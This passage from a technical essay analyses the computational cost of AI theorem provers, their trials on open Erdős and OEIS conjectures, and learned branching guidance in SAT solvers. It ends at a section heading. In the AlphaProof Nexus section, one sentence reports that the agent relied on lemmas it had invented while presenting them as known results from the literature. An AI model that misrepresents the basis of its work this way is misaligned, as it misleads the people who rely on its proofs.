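AlphaProof then proved two algebra problems and one number theory problem, each after two to three days of test-time reinforcement learning. These included Problem 6, which only five contestants solved. A separate program, AlphaGeometry 2, solved the geometry problem within 19 seconds of receiving its formal statement, according to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024). Neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Together they scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. Human contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours for all six problems. AlphaProof's two to three days per problem were elapsed time on a distributed system, so the total computation was larger than that duration suggests.

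### What a larger budget buys

Hubert and colleagues also tested AlphaProof on three sets of problems they had kept out of its formal training data. The test half of miniF2F contains 244 problems, mostly from high-school competitions. Formal-imo contains 258 past IMO problems, none of them in geometry. PutnamBench-test contains 189 problems from the Putnam, a competition for undergraduates. The budgets are measured in time on one TPU, Google's AI chip.

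| Average budget per problem | miniF2F-test | formal-imo | PutnamBench-test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 TPU-minutes, tree search | 96.3% | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| 12 TPU-hours, tree search | 97.7% | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| 50 TPU-days, test-time training | 97.5% | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| 500 TPU-days, test-time training | 99.6% | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Each budget is the average computation per problem in a benchmark, including the problems AlphaProof failed to solve, so we can calculate how much computation each additional solution took. On formal-imo, the smallest budget, 2 TPU-minutes per problem, comes to about 6 TPU-minutes per problem solved. Raising the budget to 12 TPU-hours solves another 10.5% of the problems, at about 5 TPU-days per additional solution. The next step takes about 490 TPU-days per additional solution, and the last about 10,000. The last step takes less computation on PutnamBench-test, about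 4,200 TPU-days per additional solution, but the increase is still very large.

The solve rate also varied by subject. Between the smallest and the largest budget, it rose on formal-imo from 38.6% to 75.7% in number theory, but only from 11.2% to 20.3% in combinatorics.

None of these figures includes general training. Auto-formalization took about 100,000 TPU-days and the main reinforcement learning about 80,000, on top of an initial training phase. Those 180,000 TPU-days would add 500 TPU-days per problem if spread over 360 problems, as much as the largest budget in the table, but only 12 TPU-hours per problem if spread over 360,000. Whether a trained prover saves computation overall therefore depends heavily on how many problems people use it on.

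### Writing whole proofs and repairing them

AlphaProof checks every tactic with Lean. A language model can instead write a complete proof before Lean checks it. Lin, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Goedel-Prover-V2*, trained models with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters to do this. The model first reasons at length in ordinary language and then writes the Lean code. If Lean rejects the proof, the model can use the error messages to correct it, normally up to twice.

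Researchers usually measure such models by the share of problems they solve in at least one of N attempts. On miniF2F, the larger Goedel-Prover-V2 reached 88.1% with 32 attempts per problem and 92.2% with 8,192, which left about 19 of the 244 problems unsolved. If every problem had the same chance of being solved on each attempt, the result for 32 attempts would imply a chance of about 6% per attempt, and practically no problems would remain unsolved after 8,192. The model's chance of solving the remaining problems on any one attempt must therefore be tiny, so repeating the same kind of attempt is a poor way to solve them.

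When the model could write longer texts and correct each proof up to five times, 32 attempts solved 92.7% of the problems, slightly more than 8,192 separate attempts without correction. That makes at most 192 versions of a proof per problem, although the model must also read its earlier work for each correction. The solve rate fell considerably when Lin and colleagues withheld Lean's error messages, so the benefit came partly from those messages and not only from having more tries.

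Undergraduate problems were much harder for the model. Of the 644 problems then in PutnamBench, it solved 43 with 32 attempts each, 57 when it could also make corrections, and 86 with 184 attempts and corrections. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, which is about twenty times as large, solved 22 with 32 attempts. But the smaller model's result also depended on earlier computation by the larger one, because Lin and colleagues used proofs and corrections from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 to train their model.

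### From a product of probabilities to a sum of costs

Lean rejects a whole proof if it contains a single mistake. Suppose a proof consists of 10 lemmas and a model gets each one right half the time, independently of the others. An attempt at the whole proof then succeeds with probability 1/2^10, or 1 in 1,024, so the model needs 1,024 attempts on average. If writing a lemma takes one unit of compute, each attempt takes 10 units, and the average total is 10,240 units.

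If the model can submit the lemmas separately, each one takes two attempts on average, and all ten cost 20 units. A lemma that Lean has accepted stays proved, so the system never has to write it again. In general, for k lemmas with success probabilities p1 to pk,

cost of whole attempts = k / (p1 × p2 × … × pk)

cost of separate lemmas = 1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pk

When the system proves each lemma separately, the total compute is the sum of the compute spent on each lemma, and the probabilities of success no longer multiply. This calculation assumes that the system already has a good list of lemmas, and finding one may be the hard part.

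Suppose that only one plan in 1,000 works, but that with the right plan each lemma succeeds 90% of the time. Attempting the whole proof each time then takes about 29,000 units. Proving the lemmas separately takes about 10,000 if the system uses 10 units on each bad plan before giving it up. The saving is less than a factor of three, compared with 512 in the first example. A system can do better if it recognises bad plans early, for instance by disproving one of their lemmas.

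Splitting also helps little if one of the lemmas is nearly as hard as the original goal, because proving that lemma takes most of the total search effort. Sometimes the parts cannot be proved independently. For example, a proof may have to choose a number that satisfies two later inequalities, and a number that satisfies the first may not satisfy the second. Whether the system can prove the second then depends on how it proved the first.

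Splitting reduces only the search overhead, so even in the ideal case the sum cannot be smaller than the length of the proof.

### Provers that work through lemmas

Varambally, Voice and colleagues (2025), in *Hilbert*, combined a general language model, which they call the reasoner, with a specialised prover such as Goedel-Prover-V2. The system works as follows:

1. The prover attempts the whole goal four times.
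2. If it fails, the reasoner writes an informal proof and turns it into a Lean outline with unproved lemmas. Lean checks that the lemmas would be enough to prove the goal.
3. The prover attempts each lemma four times.
4. If a lemma remains unproved, the reasoner judges whether it is true and correctly stated. If not, the system revises the outline.
5. The reasoner tries to write a short proof of the lemma itself. If this fails too, the system splits the lemma into smaller ones, up to five levels deep.

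With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reasoner, Hilbert solved 99.2% of miniF2F, all but two problems. It made an average of 548 calls to the reasoner and 391 to the prover on problems that needed splitting, and no more than about 11,300 calls in total on any problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone had solved 49.1% with 16,384 attempts at whole proofs. The budgets are similar in calls, but Hilbert also used a specialised prover, which alone had solved 92.2% with 8,192 attempts. The increase from 92.2% to 99.2% is therefore the fairer estimate of what the combination adds.

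PutnamBench had grown to 660 problems, and Hilbert solved 462 of them, or 70%. When Varambally and colleagues replaced Gemini with a weaker open model, gpt-oss-120b, Hilbert solved 88, about as many as Goedel-Prover-V2 solved without splitting proofs. Both versions of Hilbert used the same prover, so the difference came from the reasoner, which plans the proof but also proves some lemmas itself. This fits the calculation above, in which splitting a proof helps little without a good plan.

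The company Harmonic built its prover around the same idea, but its search works tactic by tactic, like AlphaProof's. *Aristotle* (2025) describes how a language model drafts an informal proof, restructures it into lemmas and translates their statements into Lean. The search program then tries to prove the lemmas. If the main theorem remains unproved, the model keeps the proved lemmas and revises the rest. For each goal, the search can also try to prove the negation, which reveals a false lemma before the system wastes much work on it. The system keeps goals that share an undetermined value together because it could not safely solve them separately.

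Aristotle solved five of the six problems of the 2025 IMO. It used a model with more than 200 billion parameters, many parallel runs and further training on its own attempts during the evaluation. The paper's main text does not report the computation used per problem, so it is unclear whether Aristotle needed less computation than other systems to find these proofs.

ByteDance's provers allow a more direct comparison because two versions ran on the same type of chip, Nvidia's H20. *Seed-Prover* (2025) reports that the first version solved 201 of 657 PutnamBench problems in its lightest setting and 331 with 18 H20-days per problem. *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports that the newer version solved 580 of 660 with 10 H20-days per problem, a little over half as much computation.

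Unlike the earlier version, the new prover submits one lemma at a time, keeps those that Lean accepts, and can search mathlib and run small programs. A separate model now turns informal proofs into lists of lemmas, and its training rewarded lists whose lemmas were both true and easier than the original statement. As with AlphaProof, training reduced the work needed later. During the prover's own reinforcement learning, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%, while the average attempt shrank from about 28,000 tokens (word fragments) to 17,000.

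*Seed-Prover 1.5* also found that the number of solved problems grew roughly with the logarithm of the computation used, so each doubling of the budget added about the same number of solutions. The system found most of its proofs within the first few hours, but some took up to 53 hours.

The following table collects the PutnamBench results. The budgets are in different units, so it does not rank the systems by efficiency.

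| System | Budget per problem | Problems solved | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2 | 184 attempts, with corrections | 86 of 644 | Lin and colleagues |
| Seed-Prover | 18 H20-days | 331 of 657 | *Seed-Prover 1.5* |
| AlphaProof | 500 TPU-days | 56.1% of 189 | Hubert and colleagues |
| Hilbert | varies by problem | 462 of 660 | Varambally and colleagues |
| Seed-Prover 1.5 | 10 H20-days | 580 of 660 | *Seed-Prover 1.5* |

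*Seed-Prover 1.5* compares its result with AlphaProof's 56.1% as if both systems had attempted the full benchmark, but AlphaProof's figure covers only the 189 problems its developers set aside for testing. The fiftyfold difference in chip-days suggests that the newer system needed considerably less compute. The exact ratio can't be determined from these figures because the systems used different chips and were tested on different sets of problems.

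### Finding the right theorem in the library

Provers can also save work by looking up results already in mathlib. When Varambally and colleagues switched off Hilbert's library search, the average number of reasoner calls on miniF2F rose from 548 to 862, and the solve rate fell from 99.2% to 97.9%. Mathlib was the same in both cases, so this saving too came from lower search overhead.

*Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) gives costs in dollars for a newer search tool. In one example, a prover using the tool finished in its seventh round of attempts instead of its 21st, which cut the cost from $10.82 to $3.24. Most of the saving came from needing fewer rounds, since the cost per round fell only slightly, from about 52 to 46 cents. In another example, the prover succeeded in round 10 with the newer tool but ran out of budget with an older one. These are individual examples,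 and the average saving may well be smaller.

### Problems with short human proofs

Competition organisers choose problems that they can already solve and that a good student can solve in a few hours, with a solution that fits on a few handwritten pages. *Seed-Prover 1.5* notes that the problems are also meant to be solvable without knowledge of particular research papers. Each problem therefore has a short human proof, although the Lean version may be much longer. One step in a 2025 IMO problem uses the fact that a line crosses at most two sides of a triangle. This is obvious from a picture but, according to *Aristotle*, cumbersome to justify in Lean, so the system found a more algebraic proof instead.

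AlphaProof failed to solve about 61 of the 77 combinatorics problems in formal-imo, even with 500 TPU-days per problem. People had already proved all of them, so human proofs of manageable length exist. The failures therefore show that either AlphaProof's search overhead was still very large on these problems or the Lean proofs are much longer than the human ones.

These successes show that training, repair and good lemmas can greatly reduce the overhead when a short proof exists. The benchmarks include only problems for which a person had already found a short proof, so the results provide no evidence about problems that have none.

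## Trials on open problems with fixed budgets

AI systems have also attempted problems for which nobody knew a proof. Companies usually announce the problems their systems solve and leave out the ones on which they fail, a habit the mathematician Terence Tao criticised in a 2026 lecture that Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) cite in *FrontierMath Erdős*. A few trials do disclose every problem attempted and at least part of the cost. With full disclosure one can calculate

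cost per resolution = spending on all attempts / number of problems resolved,

where a resolution is either a proof of the conjecture or a proof that it is false. Many reports instead give the average cost of the successful attempts, which in the trials below is more than ten times lower.

### AlphaProof Nexus and its four agents

A website run by Thomas Bloom lists more than 1,200 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős (1913–1996) and his collaborators. Some are famous, while others attracted almost no attention. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, May 2026) describes a trial on 353 statements from this list, which were all the open ones that an open-source collection then had in Lean. Google DeepMind's system, AlphaProof Nexus, resolved nine of them (2.5%) at a few hundred dollars each, including two that belong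 to a problem from 1970.

The collection splits some problems into parts and includes variants, so the nine statements come from seven numbered problems. Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of the seven unambiguously resolved.

AlphaProof Nexus has four versions, called agents. Each is a program that repeatedly calls a language model and gives it tools. All four start from a Lean file with the word "sorry" in place of the proof. Lean provisionally accepts this placeholder, so a model can write an outline (a "sketch") and fill its gaps later.

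The basic agent runs several independent copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each copy edits the file, reads Lean's error messages and edits again. If the proof still has gaps when a session ends, the copy writes notes on its progress in a comment, and the next session starts from there.

The second agent adds AlphaProof, the trained prover from the previous section, as a tool for individual lemmas. AlphaProof returns a proof, a disproof or a report of failure. Tsoukalas and colleagues show how this worked on problem 125, which concerns sums of two whole numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only those digits in base 4. The question is whether, for all large N, these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the numbers up to N. AlphaProof proved several bounds but failed on the main lemma, that no such share exists. Gemini then split this lemma into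 smaller ones about places where a power of 3 lies close to a power of 4, and AlphaProof proved them all.

The third agent drops AlphaProof and lets the copies share their sketches through a database. To build on the best ones, it needs a way to compare unfinished proofs, and Lean reports only whether a proof is complete. A cheaper model therefore ranks sketches seven at a time by how clear, plausible and original they look, and the program turns these rankings into Elo ratings like those of chess players. It then picks a sketch to continue from among the 64 with the highest ratings, using the formula

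score = rating + 0.2 × √(total visits) / (visits to this sketch + 1),

with ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. After 100 visits in total, a sketch that nobody has tried gets a bonus of 2, which outweighs any difference in rating. A sketch with nine visits gets only 0.2, so its rating matters much more.

The full agent combines AlphaProof with the shared database. It also stores AlphaProof's proofs and disproofs, so if two copies propose the same lemma, the system has to settle it only once. Tsoukalas and colleagues used this agent for all 353 statements because it had done best on competition problems. The limit was 3,000 sessions per statement.

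### What the agents cost on the nine solved statements

Tsoukalas and colleagues then ran the other agents on the nine statements that the full agent had solved. To their surprise, the basic agent, a strong general model working with Lean's error messages, solved all nine too. The full agent was two to five times cheaper on two hard problems, 125 and 138, but cost about twice as much on the rest. AlphaProof on its own, using tree search without the extra training on variants, solved none of the nine. The basic agent also solved none when it ran on smaller Gemini models.

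This comparison has a selection effect because the basic agent never ran on the other 344 statements, where it might have solved some that the full agent missed. The trial therefore doesn't show which agent would resolve more statements for the same total budget.

The dollar figures also leave out the cost of some failed attempts. For the basic agent, Tsoukalas and colleagues made 100 separate attempts at each statement and sorted them into groups, for example ten groups of ten. A group succeeded if any of its attempts did, and its cost was the total it had spent by the time of that success. Failed groups lowered the solve rate but were excluded from the average cost. If half the groups succeeded at $200 each and the other half failed after spending $400 each, the chart would show $200, but a user who kept starting new groups until one succeeded would pay $600 on average.

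The reported costs also leave out the 344 unsolved statements, a much larger omission. Tsoukalas and colleagues warn that their costs do not cover the search for tractable problems, which took a lot of computation. If every failed search had cost $300, about as much as a success, the trial would have cost roughly $106,000, or $11,800 per resolved statement. The real figure is probably higher, because the failed searches ran until they hit the limit.

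Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined the best sketches from a random sample of the failures. Often the agent had left one lemma unproved that restated the original problem in slightly different words, and telling it not to do this did not help. As the previous section explained, splitting a proof saves almost no search when one lemma is as hard as the goal. In other sketches, the agent relied on lemmas that it had made up but described as known results from the literature. A sketch can therefore have five of its six lemmas proved without being any closer to a proof.

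### Simpler agents on the OEIS conjectures

The same paper reports a second trial, on conjectures that contributors had added to the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), a database of sequences such as the primes. Gemini picked 500 of 2,649 open conjectures, with instructions to choose ones that were interesting but not famous and that suited automated proving. The team dropped eight, leaving 492 stated in Lean. The full agent proved 44 of them, or 9%.

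In August 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI published *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026), a trial on the same 492 statements. Each model used a much simpler agent, with a command line, a text editor, mathematical software and a display of the remaining budget. Each model had one attempt per conjecture and could spend up to $50 on it.

The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, resolved 147 conjectures, or 30%. A second proof checker put the number at 144.

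According to Adamczewski, the average cost of a resolved conjecture was $6 to $10, depending on the model, and the most expensive one cost $47. These averages cover only successful attempts. Most failed attempts ran until they hit the $50 cap, so we can estimate the cost with failures included by charging $50 for each:

| Model | Resolved | Average cost of a success | Cost per resolution, failures included |
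|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 30% | $10 | about $130 |
| GPT-5.5 | 26% | $6 | about $150 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 22% | $9 | about $190 |

Counting the cost of failed attempts changes the ranking. Claude Opus 4.8's successful attempts cost the most, but its total cost per resolved conjecture is the lowest because it spends less on conjectures it can't resolve.

Adamczewski also ran several models on a random subset of 100 conjectures, with a cap of $200 per conjecture. The best, Claude Fable 5, resolved 44. One of these, from 2013, limits how many numbers of the form 2^k − k are needed for their remainders on division by n to cover every possibility. Claude Fable 5 found that the limit fails at n = 550,172 and proved this in Lean. If the 56 failures had each reached the cap, they would have cost about $11,200, or $255 per resolved conjecture, not counting the successful attempts. Neither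 a more elaborate agent nor an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers raised the solve rate.

Probably few people had tried to prove these open conjectures. One prolific contributor, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of them, and for 47% the encyclopedia's entry lists no references or links. Some of the Lean statements may also misstate the conjectures. Tsoukalas and colleagues checked by hand the statements their agent proved, while Adamczewski used the collection as it stood. A wrong statement is often easier to resolve than the intended one, so some of the 147 may have little bearing on the original conjectures.

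### The cost of each further success

Adamczewski recorded how much each successful attempt cost, which gives an estimate of the solve rate under any lower cap. The rate rose by roughly ten percentage points for each tenfold increase in spending. *Seed-Prover 1.5* found a similar logarithmic pattern on problems with known proofs.

At this slope, a system that resolves 30 of 100 conjectures with a cap of $50 per conjecture should resolve 40 with a cap of $500. The 60 unresolved conjectures cost another $450 each, or $27,000 in total. The ten new successes add about $1,500, since each attempt stops once it succeeds. Each additional success therefore costs about $2,850, compared with about $130 for each of the first 30.

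If the same slope continued, the next steps would look like this:

| Cap per conjecture | Resolved, of 100 | Extra spending | Cost per further success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 30 | – | – |
| $500 | 40 | $28,000 | $2,800 |
| $5,000 | 50 | $240,000 | $24,000 |
| $50,000 | 60 | $1.9 million | $190,000 |

We can also ask what the very next success costs at a given cap. Raising the cap by $1 costs $1 for every unresolved conjecture. With a slope of ten points per tenfold increase, the extra dollar raises the expected number of successes by 0.1/(2.3 × cap) for every conjecture in the set, where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. Dividing the first by the second gives

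cost of the next success ≈ 23 × cap × share unresolved.

With a $50 cap and 70% of the problems unresolved, the next result would cost about $800, six times the average cost of the successes so far. A buyer who relied on that average would budget far too little.

The lower rows of the table extend the line arithmetically and aren't a forecast. Adamczewski's curves end at $200, and the line must flatten eventually because no system can resolve more than 100% of the conjectures, a level it would otherwise reach at $500 million per conjecture. The slope mostly reflects the spread of difficulty in this collection, where about as many conjectures took between $5 and $50 as took between 50 cents and $5. There may not be a similar number that would take between $5,000 and $50,000. A few may be impossible to prove or disprove from Lean's axioms, in which case no budget would be enough. The agents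 also see their remaining budget, so they may work differently with $5,000 than with $50.

The rise from 30% at $50 to 44% at $200 is 14 points, while the slope predicts a gain of about six points when the budget quadruples. However, the two figures come from different models and different sets, and with 100 conjectures, chance alone can easily shift the result by five points.

### Harder Erdős problems

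Epoch AI's next trial used problems that many mathematicians had tried to solve. Bloom chose 68 conjectures from the 652 problems on his website that were still open in August 2026. He looked for ones whose solution by a person would merit a paper in a high-level journal. Five models each had one attempt per conjecture, with at most $300 and 72 hours. As in the OEIS trial, they could prove the statement or its negation, and only a complete Lean proof counted as a solution.

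A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 problems, for $218 and $247. The other four models (GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5) resolved none. Adamczewski and Bloom put the expected cost of a resolution at roughly $10,000, based on $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate. That estimate depends on only two successes. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.4% to 10%, which corresponds to a cost between $3,000 and $80,000.

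An error in the run gives one measurement of the effect of a larger budget. OpenAI had not yet published prices for GPT-6 Astra, so Epoch AI calculated the model's costs at an older model's rates. The real prices were about twice as high, so the failed attempts had actually cost $545 to $572 each. With the extra money, the model also disproved problem 1, for $405, but Adamczewski and Bloom left that result out of the score because it exceeded $300. Going from $300 to about $560 per attempt thus added roughly $17,000 to the total cost and resolved one more problem. The model was also shown too high a remaining budget, and might have paced itself differently with the correct one.

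Epoch AI then made more attempts with the same model, often with larger budgets and different settings. Over all attempts, it resolved five of the 68 conjectures for more than $220,000, or about $44,000 each:

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 (disproved) | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 (proved) | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 (disproved) | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
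| 548 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 (proved) | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Another 56 conjectures had two to five attempts each, and all 172 attempts failed. If all the conjectures had been equally hard for the model, the 14 successes would be very unlikely to have fallen on just five of them. The model resolves a few conjectures nearly every time and has little chance on most of the others at these budgets, so the 3% success rate is not the chance of resolving each one. Two or three failures on a single conjecture are still weak evidence about that conjecture, as problems 548 and 571 show.

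The cost of a success varied almost sixfold on problem 74, although the statement and the model were the same each time. Some of the variation came from the model finding different arguments. Bloom's first impression was that the six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. The proofs of problem 126 also fall into three groups. That problem asks how many different primes must divide the sums of pairs taken from n whole numbers. One argument gives at least about n^(1/8) primes, another n^(1/3) and the third n^(1/2), and any of these bounds settles the conjecture.

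Problem 548 is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, proposed in 1962, that a graph with n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 connecting lines contains every tree on k points, where a tree is a connected graph without loops. Mathematicians had proved many special cases. The model proved the full conjecture by counting certain orderings of the points in two ways, and Bloom calls the proof surprisingly short and elegant. Although a short proof existed, it was hard enough to find that the conjecture stayed open for more than 60 years.

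### The extra cost of writing in Lean

Part of the $10,000 pays for writing the proof in Lean. That share is unknown but can be very large. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) gives the example of the unit distance conjecture, another Erdős problem, which an OpenAI model resolved in 18 pages of ordinary mathematics. The Lean version has 1.2 million lines, mainly because the proof cites a deep theorem that mathlib did not contain.

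In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, Binder (2026) estimates that the computing cost of recent successful solutions averaged about $110 for finding the solution and $940 for formalizing it in Lean. Binder calls these estimates highly uncertain, and they cover different sets of problems, nine for the first and 49 for the second. The $110 average excludes an extreme case, the Navier–Stokes problem about the equations of fluid flow, at an estimated $2.7 million. Neither average includes problems the systems failed to solve.

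A trial that requires Lean may therefore miss problems for which a model has found a correct argument but can't afford to formalise it.

### Falling costs and harder problems

The trials so far give the following costs:

| Trial | Resolved | Average cost of a success | Cost per resolution, failures included |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus, Erdős | 9 of 353 | a few hundred dollars | not reported |
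| AlphaProof Nexus, OEIS | 44 of 492 | about $10 | not reported |
| OEIS Open, Claude Opus 4.8 | 147 of 492 | $10 | about $130 |
| FrontierMath Erdős, GPT-6 Astra | 2 of 68 | $233 | about $10,000 |

The $10 for AlphaProof Nexus on the OEIS conjectures is an estimate its developers gave Adamczewski privately. The average cost of a success looks similar for both sets of Erdős problems, but it is a poor measure of their difficulty because no success can cost more than the $300 cap, however hard the problems are. Harder problems lead to more failures, which only the last column includes.

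Only comparisons on a fixed set of problems, such as the OEIS conjectures, can show whether search has become cheaper. Within about three months, the number of these conjectures resolved rose from 44 to 147 at a similar cost per success, with newer models and a simpler agent. The statements and the rules of Lean stayed the same, so the gain came from better or cheaper search. The size of the saving is unknown because nobody has published the cost of AlphaProof Nexus's failed attempts. On the 68 harder Erdős problems, GPT-6 Astra resolved two, while older models had resolved none with the same nominal budget.

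The success rates in the two Erdős trials are a poor measure of progress because the problems were selected differently. AlphaProof Nexus resolved 2.5% of its statements in May, from a set containing whatever volunteers had written in Lean. GPT-6 Astra resolved 3% in August, from problems that Bloom picked for their difficulty among those still open after AI systems had spent months solving the easier ones. As long as the easier problems keep being solved first, the cost per resolution on the remaining problems can rise even while the cost of solving any particular problem falls.

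First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on unpublished research problems, reports lower costs for its third batch than for its second. In October, GPT-6 Astra solved seven of the third batch's ten problems for $36, whereas OpenAI's model in the second batch had solved five for $117. A more elaborate system built on GPT-6 Astra solved nine for $1,888, so the two additional solutions cost over $900 each. Each batch uses new problems, and some of the improvement may come from the third batch being easier. All ten problems in that batch were known to have solutions of at most 12 pages, and the systems could answer in ordinary language, which helps explain why the costs are so far below those for the open Erdős problems.

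By 29 October 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 Erdős conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from one release on 6 October, which OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* attributes to an internal model. Epoch AI lists such outside solutions separately from its benchmark scores because the $300 limit did not apply to them.

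OpenAI did disclose roughly how many problems it had tried. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, 63% of them full solutions, and very roughly estimates the computation at $100 to $1,000 per result. That is about one full solution for every 17 problems attempted. If a failed attempt cost as much as a successful one, each full solution cost $1,700 to $17,000. Epoch AI's $10,000 falls within this range, but the two sets of problems differ, and only 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete Lean proof.

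Dollar cost is also an imperfect measure of search. Developers set the price of a model's output, and they can lower it because chips have improved or competitors have cut their prices. Resolving a problem then costs less even if the model tries as many wrong steps as before, so some of the fall in dollar costs may not come from lower search overhead.

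## Learned guidance in SAT solvers

The effect of learned guidance in SAT solvers is easier to measure in steps than in dollars, because solvers count their steps. Researchers can run the same solver on the same formulas with and without guidance and compare the step counts. If the guidance changes only the branching rule, any reduction in steps comes from lower search overhead.

### From a formula to a branching rule

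Most of these experiments use a graph neural network (GNN), which stores a list of numbers at every node of a graph and repeatedly updates each list using the lists at neighbouring nodes. Daniel Selsam and colleagues applied GNNs to SAT in NeuroSAT (2019), a network trained on formulas labelled only SAT or UNSAT to predict whether a formula is satisfiable. A prediction of UNSAT does not prove that a formula is unsatisfiable, so many later systems use the network to guide an ordinary solver.

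*Learning from Algorithm Feedback* (Tönshoff and Grohe, 2025) uses NeuroSAT's graph, which has one node for each literal and one for each clause. Lines connect each clause to its literals and each variable to its negation. The graph for the first section's formula, with the clauses (x or y), (not x or y) and (not y), has four literal nodes and three clause nodes.

Each node starts with 256 numbers that depend only on how many connections it has. In each of ten rounds, the network updates every clause's numbers using the average of its literals' numbers. It then updates every literal's numbers using the average of its clauses' numbers, along with the numbers of its negation. After the last round, the network combines the numbers of each variable's two literals and outputs a weight and a polarity (the value the solver should try first). In the example, y occurs in all three clauses and x in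 only two, so the network could learn to give y the larger weight.

*Learning to Rank the Initial Branching Order of SAT Solvers* (2026) uses a different graph, which has one node per variable, marks negation on the edges, and adds a node linked to every clause so that information crosses the graph in fewer rounds.

Many solvers give each variable a score and split on the one with the highest. With guidance, the solver instead picks the variable with the largest value of

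weight × score.

If x and y both score 10 and their weights are 0.9 and 1.3, the products are 9 and 13. The solver therefore splits on y first and gets the tree with five nodes instead of seven.

Tönshoff and Grohe tested this on two solvers. Glucose is a CDCL solver that raises a variable's score each time the variable takes part in a conflict, after which the score fades. The weight multiplies each increase. March is a backtracking solver without clause learning. Its look-ahead rule tests candidate variables and favours those that would leave many clauses with only two literals. This takes far more computation per decision but leads to far fewer decisions.

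The network runs once, before the search starts, and takes about 0.1 seconds or less. Calling it at every decision would be much slower, since solvers commonly make over 10,000 decisions per second. The fixed weights influence every decision, but they can't reflect anything the solver finds during the search.

### Training on the number of decisions

Nobody knows the best weights for a formula, so Tönshoff and Grohe could not train the network on correct answers. They used reinforcement learning with the number of decisions as the penalty, and call the method RLAF, for reinforcement learning from algorithm feedback. For each training formula, the program draws 40 random sets of weights and polarities close to the network's current output and runs the solver with each. A set's advantage is

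(average decisions − its own decisions) / standard deviation.

If three runs on the same formula took 800, 1,000 and 1,200 decisions, their advantages would be about 1.2, 0 and −1.2. Training then makes the guidance used in the 800-decision run more likely and the guidance used in the 1,200-decision run less likely. Comparing runs only within a formula keeps hard formulas from outweighing easy ones in training.

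Each training round used 100 formulas, which makes 4,000 solver runs, and there were 2,000 rounds. Eight million runs are affordable only if each takes a fraction of a second, so the training formulas had to be easy. Tönshoff and Grohe trained a separate network for each solver and each of three kinds of formula:

- random formulas with three literals per clause, at about 4.26 clauses per variable, where roughly half are satisfiable (200 variables in training);
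- formulas that ask whether three colours are enough to colour a random graph with no two linked points alike (300 points in training);
- formulas from an attack on the stream cipher HiTag2, in which the attacker receives some "help bits" (22 in training). Fewer help bits make the formula harder.

Tönshoff and Grohe (2026) published a version under the same title at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It describes the same method and again reports speed-ups of more than twofold in some cases.

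### Results on unsatisfiable formulas

All the test formulas were harder than those in training. This table gives the average number of decisions on the unsatisfiable ones, with about 100 formulas in each row:

| Test set | Glucose | With guidance | Change | March | With guidance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 300 variables | 726,000 | 509,000 | −30% | 11,783 | 11,757 | −0.2% |
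| Random, 350 variables | 3.63 million | 3.14 million | −14% | 52,287 | 51,846 | −0.8% |
| Random, 400 variables | 22.1 million | 20.8 million | −6% | 245,064 | 242,499 | −1% |
| Colouring, 400 points | 70,700 | 34,900 | −51% | 10,600 | 5,950 | −44% |
| Colouring, 500 points | 461,000 | 363,000 | −21% | 101,000 | 60,300 | −40% |
| Colouring, 600 points | 3.09 million | 2.81 million | −9% | 755,000 | 462,000 | −39% |
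| Cipher, 20 help bits | 51,300 | 3,540 | −93% | 1,200 | 390 | −68% |
| Cipher, 15 help bits | 225,000 | 64,200 | −72% | 52,300 | 8,260 | −84% |
| Cipher, 10 help bits | 3.75 million | 1.52 million | −60% | 680,000 | 231,000 | −66% |

The largest gain was on the easiest cipher formulas, where Glucose needed 14 times fewer decisions. On the hardest ones it needed 2.5 times fewer. On random formulas, March gained almost nothing, and Glucose's gain shrank quickly as the formulas grew.

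Dividing the hardest row of each group by the easiest shows how fast the number of decisions grew:

| Range | Glucose | With guidance | March | With guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 300 to 400 variables | 30-fold | 41-fold | 21-fold | 21-fold |
| Colouring, 400 to 600 points | 44-fold | 81-fold | 71-fold | 78-fold |
| Cipher, 20 to 10 help bits | 73-fold | 429-fold | 565-fold | 592-fold |

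Guidance did not noticeably slow the growth in any of these cases, and with Glucose it made the growth steeper. The advantage of guided search is shrinking, but it could level out at zero or somewhat above, so guided search won't necessarily become worse than unguided search.

From these growth rates, we can also express the savings as increases in problem size. On random formulas, Glucose's decisions grew by about 3.5% per added variable, so a 6% saving at 400 variables lets the solver handle about two more variables with the same number of decisions. March's 39% saving on the largest colouring formulas corresponds to about 23 more points in the graph.

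### Why Glucose's saving shrinks

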